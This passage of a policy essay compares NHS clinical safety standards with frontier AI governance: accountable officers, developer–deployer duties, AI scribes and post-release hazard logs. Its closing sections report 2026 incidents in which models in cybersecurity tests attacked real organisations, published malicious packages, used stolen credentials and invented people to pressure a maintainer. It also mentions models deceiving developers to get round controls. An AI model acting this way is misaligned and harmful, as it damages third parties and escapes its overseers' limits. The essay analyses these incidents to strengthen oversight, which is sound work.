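The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the responsible people in most detail. Its signatories agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks. A board committee oversees how the company manages these risks. Executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for managing the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management and must not run the activities that create the risks. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangement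 is working.

This resembles the division between top management and the clinical safety officer, with the important difference that the monitor is an executive. The code is less demanding about how much risk is acceptable. As in the NHS, each company writes its own criteria, though it has to justify them.

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require each large developer to name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying out its safety framework. Before deploying a model, the developer would confirm that it had implemented the safety framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, though the developer would have 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal sets no penalty for the officer, so outsiders would know whom to ask, but the officer would face little added legal risk.

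ARI also wants each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework. In ARI's plan, government examiners would check whether the company follows the framework and whether the framework is good enough. An officer who regularly faced their questions would have a reason to know the answers, even without the threat of a personal fine.

None of these measures has a close equivalent to requirement 2.2.2. An officer responsible for a framework may never have to record accepting the remaining risk of a particular model. A developer could follow all of its procedures without making clear who decided that the result was safe enough.

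### Whether naming someone helps

One reason to name a person is that an executive who might lose a career over a decision has an incentive to read the documents first, whereas a large company can plan for the expense of a fine. Naming someone also means that a worried engineer, a customer or a regulator knows whom to call, and that person can't easily reply that the matter belongs to another department.

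Some people in healthcare think the NHS has moved too far away from blaming individuals. HSJ's *Blaming individuals for care failures is sometimes the right response* argues that in trying to avoid blame, patient safety policy has lost sight of individual competence and the responsibilities of leaders. The NHS had good reasons for avoiding blame, since staff who fear punishment tend to hide mistakes. But a nurse who picks the wrong item from a confusing menu is in a very different position from an executive who ignored a warning about the menu. The NHS can protect the nurse and still hold the executive to account.

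The main danger is that the company names someone with little power and blames them when things go wrong. People in American finance have argued for years about this risk to chief compliance officers, who make sure a firm follows the law. The New York City Bar Association (2023) warned that these officers increasingly risk personal liability when regulators decide, in hindsight, that the officers should have detected a problem. It thought this would discourage good people from taking or keeping the job. The same effect would hurt AI developers most, because so few people are qualified.

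Regulators say that the fear is exaggerated. CFA Institute's *Getting Personal* quotes Mary Jo White, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2015, as saying that the agency did not second-guess compliance officers' "good faith judgments" and acted only when they crossed a clear line. This may not reassure a candidate for the job, because the regulator decides afterwards where the line was.

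Kroll's *Enforcement Focus on CCO Liability* suggests a test of when it is fair to hold a chief compliance officer personally liable. Liability may be unfair unless the officer is paid like other senior executives, has the information needed to assess risks, reports directly to the chief executive, votes on launching products and sits on an executive committee. Kroll is a consultancy and its test has no legal force, but it is useful for assessing posts in this field. A typical NHS safety officer would have no vote on launches and would probably fail most of the other conditions, so it would be wrong to punish the officer for a launch that executives chose.

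When a co-founder was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he would probably have met every criterion, but he had a conflict of interest. Someone with enough power to be fairly held liable often has a stake in the launch, so one post can't easily combine real authority with independence. The EU code addresses this by giving executive rank to someone who does not run research or products, which seems the best compromise available.

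Personal liability can also produce defensive paperwork. An executive who expects an investigation will want a thick file, and the easiest way to fill one is with signatures and reassuring reports. The Nimrod safety case was that kind of document. Investigators can discourage this by asking what the executive changed because of the evidence, since a delayed launch, a smaller trial or a restricted permission is better proof of attention than another approval form.

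Penalties may be weakest where frontier AI is most dangerous. An executive with shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars would hardly notice a fine the size of Abarca's, and after a real catastrophe any penalty might achieve little. Sanctions therefore have to apply to failures that come to light before a catastrophe, such as ignoring a safety officer's objection or releasing a model without completing its tests.

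It would make sense to hold two people at a frontier developer answerable for different things. The safety officer would answer for the honesty and quality of the assessment, but would be protected from dismissal and would not be liable for a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. An executive with the power to stop the release would sign a statement accepting that particular model's remaining risk, and would have a duty to take reasonable steps. The statement should list the remaining hazards, the evidence the executive relied on and the date the acceptance expires. If the officer objected, the objection should be attached in the officer's own words.

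## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

Hospital executives accept the remaining risk of prescribing systems that other organisations have usually designed and built. The hospital's staff cannot read the code and may never meet the people who wrote it. The NHS standards therefore require the manufacturer to explain the product's hazards to the hospital, and the hospital to assess the risk those hazards pose on its own wards.

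### What the manufacturer hands over

Requirement 3.5.3 of DCB0129, which Safehand quotes, requires the manufacturer to make each safety case report available to the product's recipient, which may be a care organisation or another manufacturer. The duty therefore also covers a company that sells software for someone else to build into a larger product.

Most makers of medical devices have no duty to give buyers a safety case report. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer keeps the risk file and has to tell customers only about the remaining risks, in the manual or on the label. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) advises hospitals always to ask for the DCB0129 report and for any controls the manufacturer has left to them. But the NHS standards do not apply to standalone medical device software that is not part of a health IT system, even when the NHS uses it, so a hospital that buys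 such an app has no right to a safety case report.

Before it buys a product, the hospital must check that the manufacturer and the product comply with DCB0129 (DCB0160, requirement 2.5.1). It must then assess any changes it makes to the product and write its own safety case. Felicity's hospital had adapted an adult prescribing system for children, so the manufacturer's report could not have covered the hazards this created.

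Both organisations must also assess third-party components. If a prescribing system relies on another company's drug database, the manufacturer's safety case must cover that database. The requirement is less clear for separate systems that exchange data with the product. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asks whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that can transfer from one system to another.

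### Passing controls to the deployer

A manufacturer cannot carry out every control itself. It can build a warning into the software, but only the hospital can train the nurses or keep paper charts for when the network fails. Requirement 6.3.1 of DCB0129 therefore lets the manufacturer pass controls to the care organisation.

A team can pass on serious hazards this way. The *Clinical Referral Information Standard* identifies 34 hazards and transfers nine of them to the software companies and care organisations that will implement it. Six of those nine have a residual rating of 4 or 5, which is unacceptable on the team's own scale. None of the 25 hazards the team kept is rated above 3. One of the transferred hazards, rated 5, is that staff might record an allergy under a diagnosis code that prescribing software cannot use, so nobody would get a warning.

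The safety report gives controls for all 25 of the hazards the team kept and for none of the nine it transferred, although a separate hazard log contains guidance for implementers. The team had a reasonable excuse, because it was writing a specification for the contents of a referral and could not stop a hospital's server from failing. It expected implementers to reduce each risk to a rating of 2, or at least to do better than people copying out the information by hand. But it did not plan to check whether they did, because it considered monitoring after deployment unnecessary for a professional standard. One of the nine hazards was that some services might refuse to use the standard, and those services are unlikely to read its safety report.

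A manufacturer's rating may also be correct only for hospitals that apply the transferred controls. If a low rating depends on five of them, and each hospital has an independent 80% chance of applying each one, only about a third of hospitals will apply all five. The others will face a higher risk than the manufacturer reported, and the manufacturer may not know which hospitals they are.

Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* handles the transfer better. A filter in Concentric's hazard log shows a hospital which controls it has to carry out. The template also includes hazards that depend on how the hospital sets up the software. For example, if the hospital has not linked Concentric to its main record system, staff may type in the wrong patient details or be unable to find a completed consent form.

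However, the template comes with the ratings already filled in, six moderate and nine low, and a conclusion that no further mitigation is required. A hospital can change these, but a busy officer could approve the conclusion before anyone had looked at how the wards would use the product. Leaving the local ratings and the conclusion blank would be safer.

### What local assessment costs

Local assessment is valuable, as HSSIB's comparison of prescribing systems showed, but it involves a lot of repetition. England has roughly 200 NHS trusts, and the average trust in the 2025 survey had 107 systems. If each trust wrote a full safety case for every system, they would produce more than 21,000, many about the same products. Most of each document would repeat other trusts' work, and only the few pages about local conditions would need local staff. NHS England is asking how to apply the standards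 more effectively when many organisations deploy similar technology.

Specialists could examine the manufacturer's part once for all trusts. NHS England already does this for some suppliers. According to *Clinical Safety*, its Clinical Safety Group must sign off the supplier's safety documents before release. NHS Digital's specialists did much the same for the agency's own products. Each trust would still have to assess its own wards, but 200 part-time officers would not each have to judge the same technical argument. But some trusts might treat national approval as a reason to skip their own assessment.

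A hazard can also be missing from both safety cases because each organisation expects the other to deal with it. Grimes and Oskrochi complain that manufacturers provide minimal documentation and leave deployers "to figure out the rest". Grimes and Oskrochi sell help with this problem, but the transferred hazards in the referral standard support their complaint.

The two safety cases can also become inconsistent after the handover. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 5* (2025) proposes a new duty for manufacturers to notify customers promptly of safety problems. The notice would describe the possible harm to patients, any workaround and when to expect a fix. Without this notice, a hospital may keep relying on a safety case that the manufacturer already knows is wrong.

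### AI tools that write the notes

Ambient voice tools, or AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the notes or a letter. They are a good test of the division because they usually involve at least three organisations: one company develops the language model, another builds the scribe, and an NHS trust or general practice uses it. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* notes that these products commonly use the same language models as ChatGPT and Claude.

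In the earlier example of the AI-drafted letter that leaves out a penicillin allergy, each party could do something about the omission, but each lacks information that another has.

| Party | What it can change | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves, and when to withdraw an old version | That anyone is using the model for clinic letters, or which letters were wrong |
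| Product maker | The instructions to the model, the letter template, and whether the software copies allergies from the record | How the developer trained the model, or why it left the allergy out |
| NHS trust | The link to patient records, staff training and audits of finished letters | Whether a recent update changed how the model writes |
| Clinician | The draft letter | That anything is missing, without checking the record |

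DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the scribe. It probably does not apply to the model developer, because a general-purpose model is not a health IT system until someone builds it into one. Requirement 3.5.3 would let one manufacturer pass a safety case to another, but the scribe's maker is therefore unlikely to receive one for the model, the scribe's most important component.

The maker still has to assess the model. It can run the model on thousands of recorded consultations, restrict what the model may write, and stay with one version until it has tested the next. Copying the allergy list straight from the patient's record would still prevent allergies from being left out, but other omissions are harder to prevent this way because some information, such as a patient's remark that she stopped taking her tablets last week, won't be in any database.

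### The NHS guidance since 2025

In its first guidance on AI scribes, published in April 2025, NHS England told organisations to assign a clinical safety officer, identify the key risks and complete the DCB0160 documents, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025).

NHS England took a much firmer position in June 2025, when Alec Price-Forbes, the national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS bodies telling them to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers whose tools did not meet its standards. In the letter, which HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* describes, he also wrote that liability for a non-compliant tool would rest with the trust, the practice or the individual clinician. SSLMCs, a local medical committee body, told GPs in a summary that any tool that summarised consultations had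 to be registered as at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest class.

NHS England was putting pressure on suppliers through their customers. This can work well when the customer is a large trust that can refuse to pay. It is much less fair to a GP who cannot tell whether a supplier's safety case is any good. NHS England notes that since February 2026 the law has allowed information standards to bind IT suppliers directly, but the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 do not yet use this power.

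NHS England published a registry of AI scribe suppliers in January 2026, initially listing 19, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. Suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains that staff carry out only "preliminary completion checks" and that a listing is not an endorsement. The registry makes the suppliers' documents easier to find, but each trust still has to judge whether they are convincing. Reviewing each safety case properly, as NHS England does for some other suppliers, would have been more useful.

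NHS England's updated *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for NHS technology leaders, closed one loophole by limiting pilots to four months and warning that running a pilot does not exempt a supplier from compliance. It also promised template hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026. By May, NHS England was still promising examples, now during 2026 and 2027, while telling NHS organisations to deploy the tools "at pace".

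### When a scribe is a medical device

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said it would regulate AI scribes as medical devices if they suggest diagnoses, or if they order tests without a clinician's approval. Tools intended only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, draft a letter, or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices.

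Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer says it is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of two scribes that work identically and produce the same summaries. Only the one whose maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is a medical device. A general disclaimer does not exempt a product if its manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere. But a company can avoid device regulation by avoiding such claims, even if doctors rely on its summaries just as much.

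The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that summarising involves judging what matters, which can influence a diagnosis. The college also warns that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. The MHRA's position is easier to defend for a word-for-word transcript, which a clinician can compare with what they heard, than for a summary, whose most dangerous fault may be an omission.

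The NHS standards apply whether or not a product is a medical device. For a scribe that only summarises, the main safety assessments are therefore now the manufacturer's DCB0129 case and the trust's DCB0160 case, so their quality matters a great deal.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, told trusts that they remained responsible for safe deployment. It advised them to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including suppliers' updates to the AI model. This is sensible advice, but the trust's contract is with the product maker, not the model developer. If the developer can change or withdraw a model at short notice, the product maker can promise the trust little more than what the developer has promised.

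### One control that everyone relies on

Model developers, the MHRA and NHS England all assume that a clinician will check the output. Developers commonly tell customers in their terms to have a qualified person review medical uses. The MHRA's examples of scribes that are not medical devices all involve clinician review. NHS England tells trusts to make sure users review and approve whatever the product writes.

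If three organisations each wrote a safety case, all three could count the same check. Suppose each assumed, as in the earlier example, that clinicians catch 80% of omitted allergies. There is only one check, so one omission in five would get through. Someone who treated it as three separate checks would expect only one in 125, underestimating the rate by a factor of 25.

The clinician's check may also be weaker than any of the safety cases assumes. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that critics of the MHRA's decision object to its reliance on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The MHRA says that manufacturers should reduce risk through design or other protective measures before they resort to warnings. A manufacturer that follows this advice would treat the clinician's check as a backup.

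The trust may have to pay if the check fails. NHS England warns that liability may default to a trust when nobody can establish another liable party, or when the supplier has too little cover. A small company that builds a scribe on a large developer's model might have little insurance. The large developer could be the best able to pay for the harm but the hardest to claim against, because the trust has no contract with it.

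### Who wrote Copilot's safety case?

No developer of a general-purpose model seems to have published a DCB0129 safety case for one. The closest is a safety case for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses language models to search documents, summarise meetings and draft text. It is unclear who wrote that safety case.

NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that a clinical safety case and hazard log are available but does not name their author. Flashman, in *Copilot has arrived in the NHS*, tentatively attributes a DCB0129 document to NHS England and asks where it is. The NHS has published such documents itself before. NHSmail's *Clinical Safety* directs readers to a safety case report and hazard log for the NHS's shared Microsoft system. The most likely explanation is that NHS England wrote or commissioned Copilot's safety case, which would mean that the customer did the manufacturer's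 job.

NHS England would know a lot about how hospital staff might use Copilot, but much less about how the model behaves or what Microsoft plans to change. Its main control is to forbid clinical use. Staff must not use Copilot for clinical decisions or diagnosis, and agents built with it should not have access to patient records.

The line between clinical and administrative work is hard to maintain, though. According to Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff*, NHS England expects Copilot to help clinicians draft letters and ward clerks discharge patients. A letter drafted in Copilot could leave out an allergy as easily as one from a scribe. Yet NHS England tells patients that Copilot "will not directly impact your care".

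Staff have also found the boundary confusing. Flashman publishes an account by a patient safety manager who found that Copilot had access to letters and files containing patient information. The manager's trust replied that nobody should put patient or staff data into Copilot, and that anyone who did would be responsible. Flashman points out that incident reviews, complaints and inquest papers are full of such data, so the manager could hardly use Copilot for the job without breaking the rule. He thinks NHS England was wrong to leave most of the roll-out to local organisations after its pilot with 30,000 users.

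Trusts are about to take on more of the developer's role. Microsoft says they will be able to build their own Copilot agents, for example to speed up complaint handling or analyse data. A trust that builds an agent for work that affects patient care would seem to be a manufacturer as well as a deployer. It would then need a safety case for each role, and its one safety officer might have to approve both.

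### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to divide responsibility along the supply chain, though it does not apply to hospitals in England. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This is more than DCB0129 seems to require of a model developer, but it is not a safety case, because the provider does not have to argue that the model is safe for any particular use or list the controls that the customer must apply.

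A company that builds an AI system on the model is a downstream provider. If the system is for a use the Act classifies as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, the company must manage the system's risks throughout its life and give deployers instructions for safe use. The deployer must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. A deployer with reason to think the system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider.

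Under the Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose assistant so that it becomes a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with information and documents, unless it has clearly prohibited customers from making such a change. A developer could therefore avoid much of this duty by adding a sentence to its terms. The NHS's ban on using Copilot for clinical decisions has a similar effect, since it turns a possible hazard of the product into a breach of the rules by the user.

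The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, model developers must supply documents to companies that do not yet have to use them in a formal risk assessment.

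The Act treats the most severe risks differently. The provider of a model with "systemic risk" must itself assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and cannot meet this duty by warning its customers. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For frontier AI, giving the provider this duty is a better starting point than the NHS standards, which rely on a care organisation to help control almost every hazard.

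### Where the division fails for frontier AI

A deployer that uses a frontier model over the internet sees only what it sends and what comes back. It can test the model on its own tasks, as an NHS trust can audit its letters, but it cannot find out whether the developer's training made the model better at passing tests, or whether the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test.

Developers could fill part of this gap with a document like the DCB0129 report. It would list the model version covered, the hazards the developer had found, and the controls the developer relies on customers to apply. System cards and usage policies each contain some of this information, but customers have to work out which rule goes with which hazard. The developer could leave out details that would help an attacker and show them to an outside reviewer instead.

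For some hazards, the developer knows more about how a model is used than the deployer does. Someone planning a cyberattack might divide the work among ten products built on the same model. Each deployer would see a few harmless-looking requests, while the developer might be able to see all of them. The NHS standards treat the hospital as knowing the most about local use, but in this case only the developer can see the pattern, so it should keep the duty to look for it.

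Developers also deploy their own models, both when they sell a chatbot directly to the public and when their engineers use a new model to write the company's code. In these cases, no separate organisation reads the safety case or can refuse to buy, whereas in the NHS a hospital's doubts can at least delay a sale.

A frontier developer could recreate some of this check by requiring any department that wants to use a model internally to write its own safety case, separate from that of the team that built the model. The department would have to state what access the model needed and what its engineers would do if the model misbehaved. This would be a weaker check than an independent customer provides, because both teams answer to the same chief executive. But the department would still have a reason to question the model's safety, because it would have to deal with the model's mistakes.

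Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack a continuing supplier. The developer can publish a safety case alongside the model but often cannot find out who is using it, send them a fix, or withdraw a dangerous version. Users can also remove some of the safeguards. The developer therefore cannot enforce the controls it transfers to users, and should decide whether to release the model on the assumption that some users will ignore them.

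A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers controls when the model changes, and its specialists can test the model as thoroughly as they like. But the hospital also takes on much of the manufacturer's work, and few hospitals have the staff for it.

Some severe risks, such as theft or sabotage during development, arise before anyone outside the developer has used the model. There is no deployer at that stage, so the developer has to control all of these risks. The NHS standards had no reason to deal with risks of this kind, because a prescribing system cannot harm a patient before a hospital switches it on.

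For the remaining hazards, developers could transfer controls to deployers, as in the NHS regime, but under a stricter rule. When scoring a hazard, the developer could count a transferred control only once the deployer had agreed in writing to apply it, was able to do so, and had reported back on whether it worked. Under this rule, the team behind the referral standard could still have passed on its nine hazards, but only to someone willing to accept them.

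## Keeping the hazard log current after release

When a hospital agrees to apply a manufacturer's controls, both have the current version of the software in mind. Section 7 of each standard covers what comes later. The manufacturer and the care organisation must each collect reports of safety problems, decide whether their safety case still holds, and repeat the risk process when they modify the system.

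Alongside the hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, each organisation keeps a safety incident log of what has gone wrong. According to *Clinical Safety Fundamentals* (Pavard, 2025), the incident log usually records when the incident happened, which version of the software was running, what staff were doing, the actual or potential harm, the quick fix, the lasting fix and who reported it. Pavard, a safety officer whose consultancy sells help with the standards, would also log near misses, frozen screens, out-of-date information and staff workarounds, since any of them may reveal a hazard before it hurts someone.

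### What should change an entry

The officer should review the hazard log after each incident report. If the hazard is missing, the team adds it. Otherwise, the team checks whether the log included the cause, whether the control worked and whether the scores were realistic.

In the example of the AI-drafted letters, the hospital expected GPs to prescribe penicillin to about two allergic patients a year. Suppose pharmacists catch three such prescriptions in the first month, before anyone is harmed. If the hospital's estimate were right, the chance of three or more in a month would be less than one in 1,000. The team should assume that the estimate is wrong and find out why.

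An update should also reopen the log. If the supplier replaces the language model behind the letters, the hospital's test on 300 old letters applies to a product it no longer uses. The AI and Digital Regulations Service tells care organisations that they may also need to reassess a device after a significant change in its surroundings. For instance, if the hospital merged with another that records allergies in a different part of the record, the allergy check might stop working for half the patients even though the software had not changed.

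New uses are easier to miss because nobody has to install anything. Staff who like the letter tool may start using it for discharge summaries, where a missing drug could matter more. Decommissioning can also create a hazard, because consultants who have relied on an automatic allergy check for three years may not go back to checking by hand on the day the hospital turns it off.

### Why logs fall behind

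Safehand considers the standards' requirements on incidents rather light. Most manufacturers have a backlog of faults and requested features, and clause 7.2.4 requires them only to resolve safety incidents "in a timely manner". Nothing specifically requires them to consider clinical risk when they decide what to fix first. Safehand would make the deadline depend on the size of the risk.

Safehand also describes a common case in which one trust finds a serious defect in a product that three other trusts use. The supplier promises the first trust a fix and explains how to work safely until it arrives, but tells the others nothing. This seldom happens with medical devices because their makers must send out safety notices.

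Officers may not have time to deal with the notices they do get. The average trust has roughly 80 systems for each full-time officer. If a quarter of those had one update a month, the officer would have 240 updates a year, about one every working day. A full review of each is feasible only when releases are infrequent. For small updates, the manufacturer could list the hazard log entries whose causes or controls had changed, so that the officer could concentrate on the few updates that need attention.

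Many older systems have no safety case to update. Hospitals that assess software only after something goes wrong rely on incident reports to prompt an assessment, but a lack of reports could mean either that the system is safe or that its users have stopped reporting problems.

Even a clear warning can fail to prompt action, as the penicillamine and Durham cases showed. The Durham clinicians may have received an accurate answer about what their emergency department's software could do, but their complaint was also a safety report. It should have led someone to reassess the risk of delayed treatment, whether or not the supplier could change the screen.

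### Two errors that lasted for years

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs used it to help decide whom to offer a statin. In 2016 the MHRA announced a problem with the version in SystmOne, a record system that about a third of English general practices used. The software had been misreading some codes in patients' records since 2009, so it put the wrong information into the formula. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, clinicians had to review patients with incorrect scores going back seven years. Press reports suggested up to 300,000 people might be affected, although the MHRA said the number was limited and the risk low.

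Incident reports were unlikely to reveal this error. If a patient's score is 8% when it should be 12%, nothing on the screen looks odd. Of 100 patients with a true risk of 12%, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke within the ten years, and their GPs would not suspect the software.

Updates offered a better chance of finding the error, because QRISK2's developers revised the formula every year, which gave the manufacturer a regular reason to test its version against theirs. However, the test had to start from coded records, since typing each patient's age, blood pressure and illnesses straight into the calculator would have skipped the faulty step. If the hazard log had listed misread codes as a cause of wrong scores, and somebody had tested for that after each revision, the manufacturer would plausibly have found the error within a year or two. There seems to have been no public inquiry,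 so outsiders cannot tell whether the log had such an entry.

The breast screening case is harder to judge. In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, told Parliament that a computer algorithm failure dating from 2009 had left an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 without an invitation to their final screening. He said between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened.

An independent review that December gave a very different account. It put the number of women at about 122,000 and attributed much of the trouble to confusion over the age at which invitations should stop. A 2013 specification said that women should receive invitations up to their 71st birthday, but the screening services had been using an earlier cut-off.

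A hazard log for the software alone would probably not have caught this, because the computers were largely doing what the services expected. But the 2013 specification changed what the system was supposed to do, and that should have reopened the log. Counting the 70-year-olds who had received no invitation in the past three years would then have exposed the mismatch in weeks instead of five years.

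The first official explanation of the screening problem was wrong about both the cause and the scale. A log entry should therefore record each diagnosis with its date and evidence, so that the team can correct an early guess while keeping it on record.

### What AI developers report after release

Frontier developers have several reporting duties after a model's release, some of them voluntary.

| Report | What prompts it | Who receives it |
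|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | A regular interval of a few months | The public |
| Updated model report under the EU code of practice | A change or event that seriously weakens the earlier safety argument, and in general at least every six months for the most capable models | The EU's AI Office |
| Serious incident report under the EU code | Serious harm, with a first report due in two to 15 days depending on its type | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
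| Critical safety incident report under California's SB 53 | An incident that meets the legal definition, normally within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use under SB 53 | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | The Office of Emergency Services |

The EU code's model report is the closest of these to section 7 of the NHS standards. The code's signatories must update the report when they have reason to think that the argument for a model's safety no longer holds, and a near miss can be such a reason. But the report goes to a regulator, so a company that builds on the model or an outside organisation that tests it may never see the new version.

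California's law has a much narrower trigger for reporting. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An NHS incident log would include a wrong dose that a nurse caught in time, but an AI company may not have to report an equivalent near miss to the state.

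### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what its staff found when they reviewed 141,006 of its test runs.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside evaluation company had left it connected.

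Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

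The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. It then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, so an incident log that relied on their reports would have stayed empty.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity exercise, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,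 and AISI found no resulting harm.

None of this appears to have killed or injured anyone, so California's law probably did not require a report. The EU code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit better.

### How the log entry would have changed

The table below shows an imagined entry in Anthropic's hazard log. The first column is a guess at what the company could have written before July, and the other columns are based on what it later published.

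| Field | Before July | After the July review | After the September assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model attacks a real organisation during a cybersecurity test | The same, with three known incidents | The same, with four known incidents |
| Causes | A test network open to the internet by mistake | Also prompts that set no limits, and a fictional target with a real company's name | Also biased reasoning and recklessness in the model |
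| Controls | A sealed test network | Also a check before each test, clear limits in the prompt, and a monitor that can stop a run | Also more alignment training, and monitors that are harder for a model's reasoning to mislead |
| Status | Risk accepted | Open, with outside cybersecurity tests paused | Open, with tests running under new rules |

The first column lists one control and no evidence that it worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment. The NHS standards would have required someone to verify that control, perhaps by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test. That check would have taken minutes, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. This is the best reason in the episode to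 think that a hazard log would have helped. Anthropic now wants outside testers to check the configuration before every evaluation.

The list of causes changed because Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have used Claude's own account to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding stronger signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

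Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had used low-level access to search for credentials, and Anthropic described this kind of recklessness in its system cards. In a hazard log, that finding would still have been open when the next model arrived, and somebody would have had to consider what a reckless model could do in a cybersecurity test. They might still have underestimated the consequences, since Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe these could be.

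A maintained log might also have affected how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company made two versions of the model, one with extra training tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of getting round it. Anthropic released the version without these tasks because staff found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

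In NHS terms, Anthropic had removed a control. The team should then have listed the hazards the control was meant to reduce and explained why the risk was still acceptable without it. Anthropic might well have made the same choice, since it had little evidence at the time that the tasks worked, but it would have had a written reason to watch the released model for recklessness.

AISI's case is a clearer example of a risk that somebody accepted and then left alone. With earlier models, it had judged that the benefits of internet access outweighed the danger. AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If the acceptance had carried an expiry date, or if a rule had reopened it for every more capable model, AISI would have had to decide again before Mythos 5 went online. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*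 (2026) reports that by the time the institute resumed most of its tests in October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests.

A hazard log's usefulness depends on the decisions people make about its entries. In April, before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed such warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. A hazard log would have recorded who dismissed each warning and why, but the reviewer could still have been wrong.

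### Who should have been told

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July. On Monday 27 July it notified its evaluation partner and began contacting the three victims. AISI's runs, which used the same model that had published the malicious package, went wrong between 25 and 28 July. Neither Anthropic's July account nor AISI's incident report mentions a warning to AISI during that period.

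This looks like Safehand's example of a supplier that tells one trust about a defect but not the others. If Anthropic had immediately alerted everyone testing Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards, AISI might have cut off internet access before its first bad run. Anthropic could evidently have identified these organisations, because in August it asked everyone testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices.

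Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because it had known about the incidents for only a day when AISI's trouble began on a Saturday. It also thought the cause was one partner's faulty set-up, which would have seemed irrelevant to a tester that had opened the internet on purpose. A warning sent before anyone knew the cause would have been more useful. Anthropic could have reported just that Mythos 5 had attacked real organisations during a test and that the reason was still unclear. OpenAI's disclosure was already public, so AISI also had a separate reason to act.

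By late October, following this hazard required at least seven documents from Anthropic and AISI, some of which corrected earlier ones. Anthropic has said it will set up a regular process, with clear criteria, for publishing what it learns about its models between system cards. These updates would be more useful to testers and customers if each new finding linked to an entry they could look up.

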